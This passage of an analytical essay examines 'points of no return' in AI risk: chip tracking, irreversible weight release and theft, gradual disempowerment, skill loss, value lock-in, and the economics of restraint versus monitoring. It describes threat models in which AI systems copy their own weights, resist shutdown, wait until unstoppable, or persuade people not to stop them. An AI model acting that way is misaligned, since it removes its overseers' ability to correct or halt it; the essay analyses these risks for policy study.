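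The author then adjusts the figures for how much difference one person's work could make. If powerful AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, and it is easier to tell which companies and politicians will matter. The author therefore weights the period before 2029 three times as heavily as the years from 2029 to 2036, and the period after 2036 a third as heavily. This raises the share before 2029 from 15 to 44 per cent and cuts the share after 2036 to 13 per cent. The author admits that the multipliers could be totally wrong, since they come from survey answers to a slightly different question. They are too uncertain to set policy by, but they illustrate how a small group of specialists could have its best opportunity now while governments have theirs later.

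A date can be useful even if the loss is gradual. People mature gradually, but legislatures still set a voting age. Similarly, a government can choose a date or condition at which it will stop waiting, as long as everyone understands that somebody chose it and can be asked to defend the choice.

### Four things to specify

A usable definition therefore needs more detail than Kokotajlo gave it. A point of no return is the time after which a given group, using given means, has less than a stated chance of preventing a given outcome. Anyone who claims that one is approaching, or has passed, should be able to answer four questions:

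1. Whose influence is running out?
2. Which outcome are they trying to prevent?
3. By what means could they prevent it?
4. How small does their remaining chance have to be before it counts as "too late"?

The means have to be things the group knows how to do and could organise in time. Without this limit, there would never be a point of no return, because, as another reader of Kokotajlo's post observed, somebody could always happen to type the code of a friendly superintelligence.

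Two sensible people can agree about everything that is happening and still disagree about whether it is too late, because they answer these questions differently. In *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the point of no return where, if an AI wanted to eliminate humanity, people "would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping it". He is considering what all of humanity could do, while Kokotajlo considers only the people who work on AI risk. In Kokotajlo's persuasion scenario, it is too late for those people because nobody in power will listen to them. But humanity could still shut down every data centre if it wanted to, so Alexander's point has probably not arrived.

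Alexander allows for two ways of reaching a point of no return. An AI might become able to eliminate humanity immediately, or AI might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to leave a path towards elimination. He thinks the easiest route is an AI so persuasive that it talks people out of stopping it. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the point comes within three years of AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and an even chance that it comes within ten. He calls these figures a "hand-wavey" combination of his other guesses. He also gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be longer than 50 years.

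The size of the group also matters for the argument about rivals. An alliance can do anything one of its members can do alone, so its point of no return can't come before the member's if the outcome, the means and the required chance are the same. It may be too late for the United States to prevent some dangerous system by halting its own companies, but not for the United States and China to prevent it together.

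### An untracked cluster

An example with invented numbers makes the effect of the means easier to see. Suppose governments want to stop anyone from secretly training a particular dangerous model. They do this by tracking large clusters, which are groups of chips linked together to work on one task. Training the model takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The largest cluster that governments could miss can perform 10²⁵ in a training run of reasonable length, which is a hundredth of the number required. So for now, nobody can train the model in secret.

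But researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, so the number of operations needed falls each year. An untracked cluster will be sufficient once that number has fallen by the factor of 100. If it falls 3-fold a year, this takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. If it falls 60-fold a year, it takes only 1.1 years.

The governments could respond by tracking smaller clusters. If they track clusters a tenth as large, the gap grows from a factor of 100 to 1,000.

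| What the largest untracked cluster can supply | Years left if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Years left if it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁵ operations, doubling every year | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The better tracking gains about two years if progress is slow and less than seven months if progress is fast. This tracking would probably also cost much more, because there are more small clusters than large ones. In the last row, the governments don't improve their tracking, and the untracked clusters become more powerful as people buy better chips.

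A government could know exactly how much compute the model needs today and which clusters its monitoring misses, and still be wrong about the date by three years because it misjudged how fast training was becoming more efficient. When the date arrives, it is too late only for this method. Governments might still find the builders through informers or stop them from buying chips, but they would have to work out separately how long those methods would remain useful.

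### When people find out

The point of no return is when it becomes too late to prevent the harm, which is different from when people notice and when the harm occurs. In the ball example, it is too late after 5 seconds and the harm occurs after 14.3. In the cluster example, it might be too late after 4.2 years, but perhaps nobody trains the model until the sixth year or uses it to hurt anyone until the seventh. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same distinction about climate change, where the effects come long after the emissions. Ord says that people should concentrate on "the time when you can do something about it".

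The point of no return can't come after the harm, but people can notice the problem at any stage. If they see the point of no return coming and have enough time to respond, they can act to prevent the harm. If they notice after that point but before the harm, they can't prevent it, though they may be able to limit the damage, which is a different outcome with its own, later point of no return. If the harm is what alerts them, their monitoring has failed as a warning.

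Some people expect a smaller disaster to alert everyone in time. Alexander calls such an event a warning shot, but only if it frightens people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism, or as much as Covid frightened them in March 2020. He thinks there is an even chance that one will happen before the point of no return.

He is hopeful because today's AI systems fail in strange and uncoordinated ways. A system clever enough to do something horrible might be too impulsive to wait until nobody could stop it. Even a rational system might gamble early because it would expect its developer to replace it soon. However, people will probably be slow to let AI control anything dangerous, so an erratic system may never get the chance to do serious harm. By the time people do hand over that control, the system may be clever enough to wait. Companies and journalists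 could also dismiss small failures, such as a crash by a self-driving car, as ordinary bugs.

Alexander's even odds are one blogger's guess. But if a capable system would wait, any plan to act only after a frightening event has a serious flaw, because the most dangerous systems would be the least likely to cause one.

### Can political will come back?

A government may notice in time and have the means to act, and still do nothing. *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (Gabriel Alfour, 2025) accounts for this with two points. The "hard" point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop humans from turning them off. The "soft" point comes when people could still turn them off but won't want to, for instance because the systems are too intertwined with the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic relationships. Alfour thinks the soft point will quite likely come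 first, and that it is about as difficult to recover from as the hard one.

In the full essay, Alfour describes the soft point a little differently, as the time when there is "not enough geopolitical will left" to turn the systems off. A reader objected that governments with no will to stop AI today may gain it later and then lose it again, so it was unclear why a lack of will would be a point of no return. Alfour conceded that he had written this badly. He had meant an irreversible state in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains.

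They also disagreed about how far this has already gone. Alfour thinks a single member of the G20 group of large economies could once have made banning superintelligence a priority, but that this is now inconceivable. The reader found it easy to imagine. China's leader might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and demand international negotiations. In a democracy, mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power, although the reader admitted that four years between elections is a very long time at the current pace of AI. The reader also doubted that any of this would stop a small developer.

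The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are evidence that the will has not gone completely. But they were so brief that we can learn little from them about whether a government could keep up that kind of pressure.

Another reader gave an example closer to what Alfour fears. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because people were fond of it. This is some evidence that attachment to a model can lead a company to reverse a decision, but OpenAI still had the power to refuse.

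This reader would put the real point of no return at the moment when even the people in charge can no longer discover that an AI system is misaligned, or can no longer act on the discovery. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, a company suspects that one of its systems, Agent-4, is misaligned. The reader thinks that in one of the scenario's two endings, it becomes too late when the people in charge clear Agent-4. If nobody had ever suspected the system, the point would have come earlier, with decisions such as allocating too little compute to checking whether it was aligned. Such a decision would look like routine budgeting, and an outside monitor would probably have no reason to report it.

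The soft point is best understood as the time after which political will can't recover before the hard point arrives. The objection to it is right that a lack of will isn't permanent in itself, but will that returns after the hard point is no use. Suppose people will be able to switch off a dangerous set of systems for only the next three years, and that winning an election on the issue and passing a law would take four. It is already too late for them to do it by that route, even if public opinion is certain to change.

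To use that definition, a government would have to estimate how long it takes for people to change their minds and act, which is much harder than counting chips. That time also depends on what they would have to give up. It would be much harder to switch off a system that runs hospitals and the electricity grid than one that writes advertisements.

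## What in AI could become irreversible?

Political will that returns is useless to a government that has lost every practical means of acting. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett looks for developments that could take those means away. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that favours restraining AI, and readers should allow for that, but his question doesn't depend on his views. He asks whether the major governments could still stop frontier AI development if they one day decided that going further was too dangerous.

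### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett tests each development against one plan. Under it, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

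The purpose is to prevent anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses the term for a model that could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build one that could, and for any model that someone could modify to do either. So he specifies the group, the means and the outcome, but not how small the governments' chance of success must be before it counts as too late.

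He finds 15 developments that could defeat the plan, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Developers evade the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread over many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | |
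| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that acts autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI or supports its development; geopolitical changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; governments fail to deter violations |

Everything in the "almost impossible" column is either software or an idea. People can copy both at almost no cost, and one surviving copy is enough to bring back the rest. Chips and political arrangements are easier to reverse, because chips are physical objects and political arrangements depend on people who can change their minds.

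The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he gives no explicit test for them. Reading them one at a time can also be misleading, because reversible developments can cause irreversible ones. By his account, eight of the other 14 developments could directly lead to somebody training a dangerous model. One of the eight is states refusing to admit inspectors. He rates this as reversible, and there is a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But if a state trains a dangerous model while refusing inspection, admitting inspectors later won't undo that.

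The broad definition of a dangerous model is also hard to apply, because developers already use AI systems in the research that produces new ones, and there is no agreed measure of "substantial" help. Two governments could look at the same model and disagree about whether the event they feared has already happened. Barnett believes no reliable indicator would show a point of no return approaching.

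His plan also sets a demanding standard. He acknowledges that much of it matters less to a government that would accept lower assurance, for example by relying mainly on making companies pay for the damage they cause. Such a government would have less to lose from the spread of chips, but it would also be less safe.

### Why nobody can take back a trained model

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Developers divide training among thousands of chips because it would otherwise take too long. Answering one question only requires holding the finished weights in memory and doing the calculation for a short piece of text. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

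Officials who want to prevent training can therefore look for a few huge facilities, but to prevent people from using an existing model, they have to look for small clusters that could be in any room. This is why Barnett would much rather stop dangerous training than contain the resulting model.

A small cluster does limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. If one copy of the model needs ten chips, a developer with 100,000 chips can run 10,000 copies at once, while a thief with ten chips can run one. The difference matters a great deal if the danger comes from a huge number of copies doing research, but hardly at all if the danger is a recipe for a biological weapon, which one copy could supply.

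If a government orders one of its companies to delete a dangerous model, the company may obey, but rival governments can't be sure that it has. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save further copies, called checkpoints, as they go. Tamper-proof logs wouldn't prove that every copy was gone, because somebody might have extracted the weights through a side-channel attack, in which an attacker infers what a chip is processing from physical traces such as its power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider. Inspectors would have to show that no copy exists anywhere, and according to Barnett nobody yet knows how to do that.

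So even if the model is gone, rivals will still have to plan as if it existed. The problem is worst between adversaries. A government dealing with a cooperative domestic company might reasonably accept less than proof.

Releasing the weights is much harder to reverse, because the company can no longer look for misuse or withdraw the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and adds that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. If a company gives the weights to only a few partners, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

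Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if the marginal risk of each one is acceptable. A government that judges each release only by its marginal risk might not notice the total until after the tenth release, and it can't recall the earlier nine.

Stealing a model's weights would have much the same effect as releasing them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case of such a theft. But intruders had broken into Microsoft's email systems, and research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, and the owner may never notice.

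A model that spreads by itself would be the hardest to take back. Barnett describes systems that could obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down. He cites a RAND report that considered extreme responses, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disrupt electronics on the ground and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might not work, partly because some data centres have shielding.

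Uncontrolled spread could be irreversible without being catastrophic. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2024) compared it with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without bringing down the internet. Barnett agrees that some self-spreading systems might do little harm. But the comparison fits weak systems much better than very capable ones, because most viruses do only what they were programmed to do, while the systems that worry Barnett would change their methods when defenders responded. The comparison also dates from May 2024, when experts broadly agreed that existing systems were too limited to pose a significant risk of escaping control.

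### Chips and methods that spread

Chips are easy to track while a few places hold most of them. Barnett reports that a small number of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. But smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Governments may also make tracking harder by stockpiling chips before a ban or by refusing to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

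The capacity for secret training depends on how many chips governments can't find, not on what share of the total those chips make up. Suppose, hypothetically, that the world has 2 million AI chips and governments can locate 98 per cent of them. The missing 40,000 might be enough to train a frontier model. If the world later has 20 million chips and governments can locate 99 per cent, their tracking has improved, but 200,000 chips are now missing.

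Barnett writes that widespread dispersal of chips "might be effectively irreversible", although in his table he rates it only as difficult to reverse. The milder rating seems right. Nobody can copy a chip like a file, and chips wear out, so the hidden stock would slowly shrink as long as governments kept control of the factories.

Better training methods weaken limits on compute, because they let people do more with the chips they have. In the earlier example of the untracked clusters, better methods brought the date closer. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would be useless, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is published.

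AI companies and smaller groups also continue to publish research on distributed training, which lets separate clusters work together on one model. A builder could use it to divide a large training run among clusters too small to attract attention. Governments could still respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them.

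They could also try to delay methods that nobody has discovered yet. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Automating AI R&D would remove this advantage, since anyone with a suitable model and enough chips could do the research without recruiting those people.

### Gradual disempowerment

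*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence that might never have an obvious date, unlike a training run or a release.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company, but much of their influence isn't deliberate. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Firms pay people to work, and people spend the money on what they want, so the economy tends to produce it. A government that needs its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and one that needs soldiers can't treat the soldiers' families too badly.

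If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the ties would weaken. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil revenue. Automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power. People might not feel poorer, because the economy could grow quickly while their influence over it fell.

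Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another can simply move the problem. If wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, which helps them become richer still.

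Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", and much of their reasoning rests on history. Societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they still relied on people to function, so people kept some influence. Societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Institutions that could run without people would not be constrained in either way.

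One objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that in such accounts every feedback makes the decline worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them and organise, so events may take another course or reverse. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely.

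He is probably right that the path won't be smooth, but that doesn't mean people would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear. If they are right, resistance has its best chance early, while people's work still matters.

Large, entrenched networks have changed before. American railways used more than 20 incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and a single standard replaced them after the Union's victory. Jedlička uses this example to show how one political event can set a technology's course. But the railways had a working alternative to switch to. A country that wanted to stop running its hospitals with AI would need people who could do the work, and by then hospital staff might have forgotten how.

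### Losing the skill to take over

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this kind of forgetting mathematically. It starts from studies of people who had come to rely on a tool. In one, students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17 per cent lower than other students in an exam without it. In another, 19 experienced doctors used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the bowel. When they stopped using it, their detection rate was 21 per cent lower than before.

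In the model, H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign is learning, and α sets its speed. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, which is why the formula includes (1 − D). They learn faster if they already know something, hence (H + ε), where ε is a small number included so that a complete beginner can still learn a little. Learning slows as they approach full competence, hence (1 − H). The last part, βHD, is forgetting, which gets faster as people delegate more.

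Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability on the same scale. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy one another. D̄ is the average level of delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of this social pressure. The two equations can produce a vicious circle: people who delegate lose skill, the AI then looks better by comparison, and they delegate more.

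Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps at different levels of AI capability (K). When K was below 0.80, human capability stayed above 0.80. Average human capability was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90, and less than 0.05 at K = 0.95. They put the critical level of K at about 0.85, where human capability falls most steeply. With other settings, the critical level ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

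This critical level is not very robust. In the equations, a society with full capability and no delegation remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse at lower K to random variation in the simulation, which can push people over the boundary into dependence. The result also depends on people's starting capability and delegation. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks. When Park and colleagues started the equations at 0.95, with 2 per cent of tasks delegated, capability stayed near 1 for every value of K below 1.

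Recovery is slow because people need some skill to learn more. Park and colleagues set α at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, so if capability has fallen to zero and people stop using AI altogether, capability grows at first by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per time unit. Their paper gives two conflicting recovery times, 77.8 time units and about 2,000. The second is 1 ÷ 0.0005, which ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving their equation gives about 92 units to get from 0 to 0.5, with about 50 of those spent on the first 0.1.

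Losing the skill can take just as long. If people delegate everything and β is 0.05, a value that Park and colleagues also test, they take about 92 units of time to lose 99 per cent of a skill. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegating. In the model, lasting harm occurs mainly because people keep delegating. While D stays near 1, they hardly practise, so they hardly learn, however much time passes.

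A lost skill may be harder for a profession to recover than for one person. A doctor who is out of practice can learn from colleagues, but if every doctor has forgotten the skill, somebody has to rebuild it from written records. Park and colleagues therefore recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

The data support the forgetting much better than they support the collapse. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose β to match a single measured decline, so the equation was bound to fit. Their best test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the capability equation accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. But they used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, nearly all of the period came before AI chatbots were common,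 and schools changed in many other ways. They accept that these data can't establish a cause. They also say that nobody has yet observed the critical level, which is a hypothesis drawn from the model.

The estimates of K give another reason for doubt. Park and colleagues compared AI systems with human experts on four standard tests and put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. Taken literally, that score would mean AI passed the critical level more than three years ago, but they treat such scores as upper bounds because a system can do better on tests than in real work.

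Park and colleagues propose compulsory practice as a remedy. With K at 0.9, having people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their capability from 0.159 to 0.305. The researchers correctly describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full competence.

Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They call it "highly speculative" that individuals' loss of autonomy could add up to change society as a whole, and they know of no good method for detecting such an effect. It is hard even to tell whether someone is temporarily adjusting to a new tool or permanently losing a skill.

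### Values that nobody can change

People can usually relearn a skill if they want it back. More extremely, a society could lose the ability to want something different. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make this technically possible, because somebody could perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values and build institutions that would competently pursue them. In their summary of the paper, they estimate that such institutions could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

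Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors have other ideas. Officials also reinterpret their orders, or quietly ignore them. An institution run by AI could avoid much of this by storing its goals as data, making exact copies, and comparing them to catch errors. Its staff would also never retire. A founder with cruel or merely mistaken values could then impose them on every later generation.

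The argument is that lock-in would be feasible, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that it will happen. Somebody would still have to gain enough power to set up the institution, and the institution would have to survive its rivals. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, names lock-in as a weak point in the blog's case that this could be the most important century in history. It says that the blog's treatment of lock-in was sketchy and that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since written one, building partly on Riedel's unfinished work, but nobody can test a prediction about the next million years.

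A much shorter lock-in would be bad enough. If a government used AI to prevent any challenge to its rule for 200 years, nobody alive at the start would live to see it end. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might begin: a state uses AI-assisted surveillance to predict unrest and suppress it before people can organise.

### What restraint can cost for good

Holding AI back can also do permanent harm, since some patients will die waiting for a delayed cure. Compulsory practice without AI has the same drawback on a smaller scale. A hospital that requires its doctors to work without AI one day a week will help them keep their skills, but on that day they may miss a tumour that the AI would have found. Bengio and colleagues caution that forcing people to work without AI could limit its benefits.

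Restrictions on AI might also be hard to undo. Barnett's plan would put every large cluster under surveillance and might require regular interviews with AI researchers about their work. Governments would have to build a powerful system of control that they might want to keep after the danger had passed. Kulveit and colleagues see a related risk in asking the state to protect people from AI's influence on culture, because the state could gain great power over what citizens read and believe.

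Patients who die because a medicine is delayed can't be brought back, but the government can still approve the medicine and help everyone who falls ill afterwards. Once a dangerous model is released, no government decision can restore the earlier situation for anyone. If the two harms were equally large and equally likely, this difference would be a reason to accept the delay. But a government can't assume they are equal, and it has to choose before it knows whether the model is dangerous.

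## When does watching beat holding back?

A government that has to decide before it knows whether a technology is dangerous can add up the likely benefits and harm. It should also count what it could do later with better information, if it still has a choice then. Economists worked out how to include this in the 1970s, in debates about wilderness and motorways.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a stretch of wild land. Nobody knows how much people will value the wilderness in future, but they will know more later. If people leave the land wild, they can still develop it next year, but they can't restore the wilderness once it is gone. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, or option value. According to the OECD, this value exists only when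 uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn occur together.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are risk-neutral (they care only about the average result of a gamble).

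A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose releasing an AI system brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. The system has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it brings no benefit in the second period and does damage of 100. Everyone learns whether the system is harmful at the start of the second period, but by then nobody can withdraw a system already in use.

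- Releasing the system at once is worth 10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −2.
- Never releasing it is worth 0.
- Waiting for the truth, and then releasing the system only if it is safe, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20. If the damage were 80 instead of 100, releasing the system immediately would be worth +2. A planner who compared only "now" with "never" would then make the mistake Henry described and approve the release, although waiting would still be worth 8.

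### How reliable must the monitoring be?

People who prefer monitoring would release the system, watch it closely and step in if it proved dangerous. Let q be the chance that this prevents the damage if the system is harmful. Monitoring then reduces the expected loss of 20 by 20q, so monitored release is worth −2 + 20q. That is better than waiting, which is worth 8, if q is more than 0.5.

To see where that figure comes from, call the benefit per period b, the chance of harm p and the damage L. Monitored release is worth b + (1 − p)b − p(1 − q)L, and waiting is worth (1 − p)b. Subtracting one from the other leaves b − p(1 − q)L, so monitoring is better when

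q > 1 − b/(pL)

Releasing a system under monitoring is better than waiting only if the benefit of not waiting exceeds the harm that monitoring would fail to prevent. If the damage is 1,000 instead of 100, q, the probability that monitoring works, has to be more than 0.95. With monitoring that works nine times out of ten, release is worth 16 when the damage is 100, twice as much as waiting. When the damage is 1,000, release with the same monitoring is worth −2, so the government would do better to ban the system forever.

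Preventing the damage requires someone to see the danger before the point of no return and someone to act effectively on the warning, so q depends on both chances. If each is 70 per cent, q is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and waiting is slightly better even in the milder case. For q to reach 0.95, two equal chances would each have to be about 97.5 per cent. Better tests can raise only the chance of seeing the danger. Even with perfect tests, a government that acts effectively on half the warnings it receives would only break even in the milder case, so it would gain more from improving its ability to act.

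False alarms raise the requirement further. Suppose officials have a chance f of withdrawing a safe system by mistake at the start of the second period. The average loss is 0.8 × 10 × f = 8f, so q must exceed 0.5 + 0.4f. If f is 0.25, q must exceed 0.6. Officials can catch more real dangers by reacting to weaker signs, but they will also withdraw more safe systems. But if the damage is 1,000, the same rate of false alarms raises the requirement only from 0.95 to 0.96. A government that fears a very large loss should therefore tolerate many false alarms.

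### When the restriction can't be undone either

In the example, the only loss from waiting is the missed benefit. Real restrictions also use up money and effort that nobody can recover. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) discusses a power station that has to install equipment to clean its smoke. If the pollution later turns out to be harmless, the owners can't get their money back. This is a reason to delay the rule, while the possibility of permanent environmental damage is a reason to adopt it sooner.

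Pindyck calculates how much the sunk cost matters when a policy permanently ends emissions and the social cost of pollution fluctuates unpredictably. He finds that the government should wait until the social cost reaches a multiple of the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify acting. The multiple depends on how unpredictable the social cost is. With a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, no upward or downward trend in the social cost, and yearly fluctuations of about 20 per cent, the multiple is 2.

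Other economists have found that irreversible damage doesn't always favour early restraint. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighs the risk of emitting too much against the risk of buying pollution controls that turn out to be unnecessary. In an earlier model that Pindyck describes, Kolstad found that people should pollute less now if they expect to learn faster, as long as pollution controls involve no sunk costs. If controls do have sunk costs, expecting to learn faster could justify either more or less pollution now.

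Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility And Learning*, adapted an empirical climate model and found that for most parameter values, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now. A possible reason is that if people can still make deep cuts after they learn the truth, some of today's expensive cuts may prove wasteful. But Saphores and Carr conclude that when uncertainty about the environment is large enough, people should curb emissions immediately.

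These results show that option value doesn't automatically justify halting AI. Suppose holding back in the two-period example has an additional unrecoverable cost of 4, perhaps because companies dismantle research teams. Waiting is then worth 4, and monitoring has to work only 30 per cent of the time to beat it. But if the damage is 1,000, the same cost lowers the required success rate only from 95 to 93 per cent.

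Greenhouse gases also accumulate gradually, so a government that waits a year before cutting emissions adds one year's pollution to a large existing stock. But publishing a dangerous model's weights may do all the irreversible damage in an afternoon. The climate results therefore apply more to AI's slow effects, such as growing dependence, than to the release of a dangerous model.

### Evidence that comes only from use

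Holding back to learn more makes sense only if people will learn more while they hold back. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they developed the land. That is plausible for wilderness, since people can learn how much future visitors will value it without first building a dam there, but it is less plausible for AI.

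In his model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans distinguishes "lab learning", in which tests reveal the harm before anybody adopts the technology, from learning by doing, in which only real use reveals it. Laboratory tests work well for many drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still affect how millions of people behave after a few years.

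In Gans's model, a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings a known benefit, but if AI is harmful, the damage exceeds that benefit. The probability that the planner discovers a harmful AI after the first period equals the share that adopted it, so full adoption always reveals whether AI is harmful.

Suppose the benefit is 10 and the possible damage is 30, and ignore discounting. If the planner cannot learn, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is less than a third. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of one half, because the planner can stop after one bad period but can benefit for a second period if the first goes well. The need to learn by doing therefore favours faster adoption.

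If adoption is irreversible, the planner should be more careful but may still want to start. With a 25 per cent chance of harm, a planner who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere should begin with three-quarters of the economy. With a 35 per cent chance, a planner who would otherwise reject AI should begin with about 46 per cent. These figures are derived from Gans's payoffs because some of the formulas in the 2024 draft contain algebraic errors.

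Gans's argument makes a large difference to the two-period example when the damage is 100. If waiting reveals nothing, releasing the system in the second period would be worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −12. The government would therefore never release it, and waiting would be worth 0 instead of 8. Monitored release would then need a q of only 0.1 to match waiting. But if the damage is 1,000, it would still need a q of 0.91, compared with 0.95 when waiting reveals everything. The need to learn by doing is therefore a strong argument against waiting when the possible harm is moderate, but a weak one when it is enormous.

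A small trial may be better than either. Suppose the government lets a tenth of users have the system in the first period, and this is enough to reveal the truth. If the full damage would be 100, the trial is worth 1 + 8 − (0.2 × 10) = 7, nearly as much as waiting when the truth would emerge without a trial. If the full damage would be 1,000, the same trial is worth −11, and the government would have to limit it to about a hundredth of users.

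These calculations assume that a tenth of the users can do only a tenth of the damage. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it fails for a model that can copy itself to other computers, or one that a single user could use to make a biological weapon. A trial of such a model might be as risky as releasing it to everyone. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and his conclusions are most convincing for harms of that kind.

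### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn as time passes, no matter how few of them use the technology. The new technology improves faster than the old one, and every sector of the economy can switch to it. But it may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. The planner is risk-neutral.

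Their main result is that adoption should usually be gradual. Sectors where the technology could do the least harm should switch first, and adoption should speed up as years pass without a disaster and people become more confident that none is coming.

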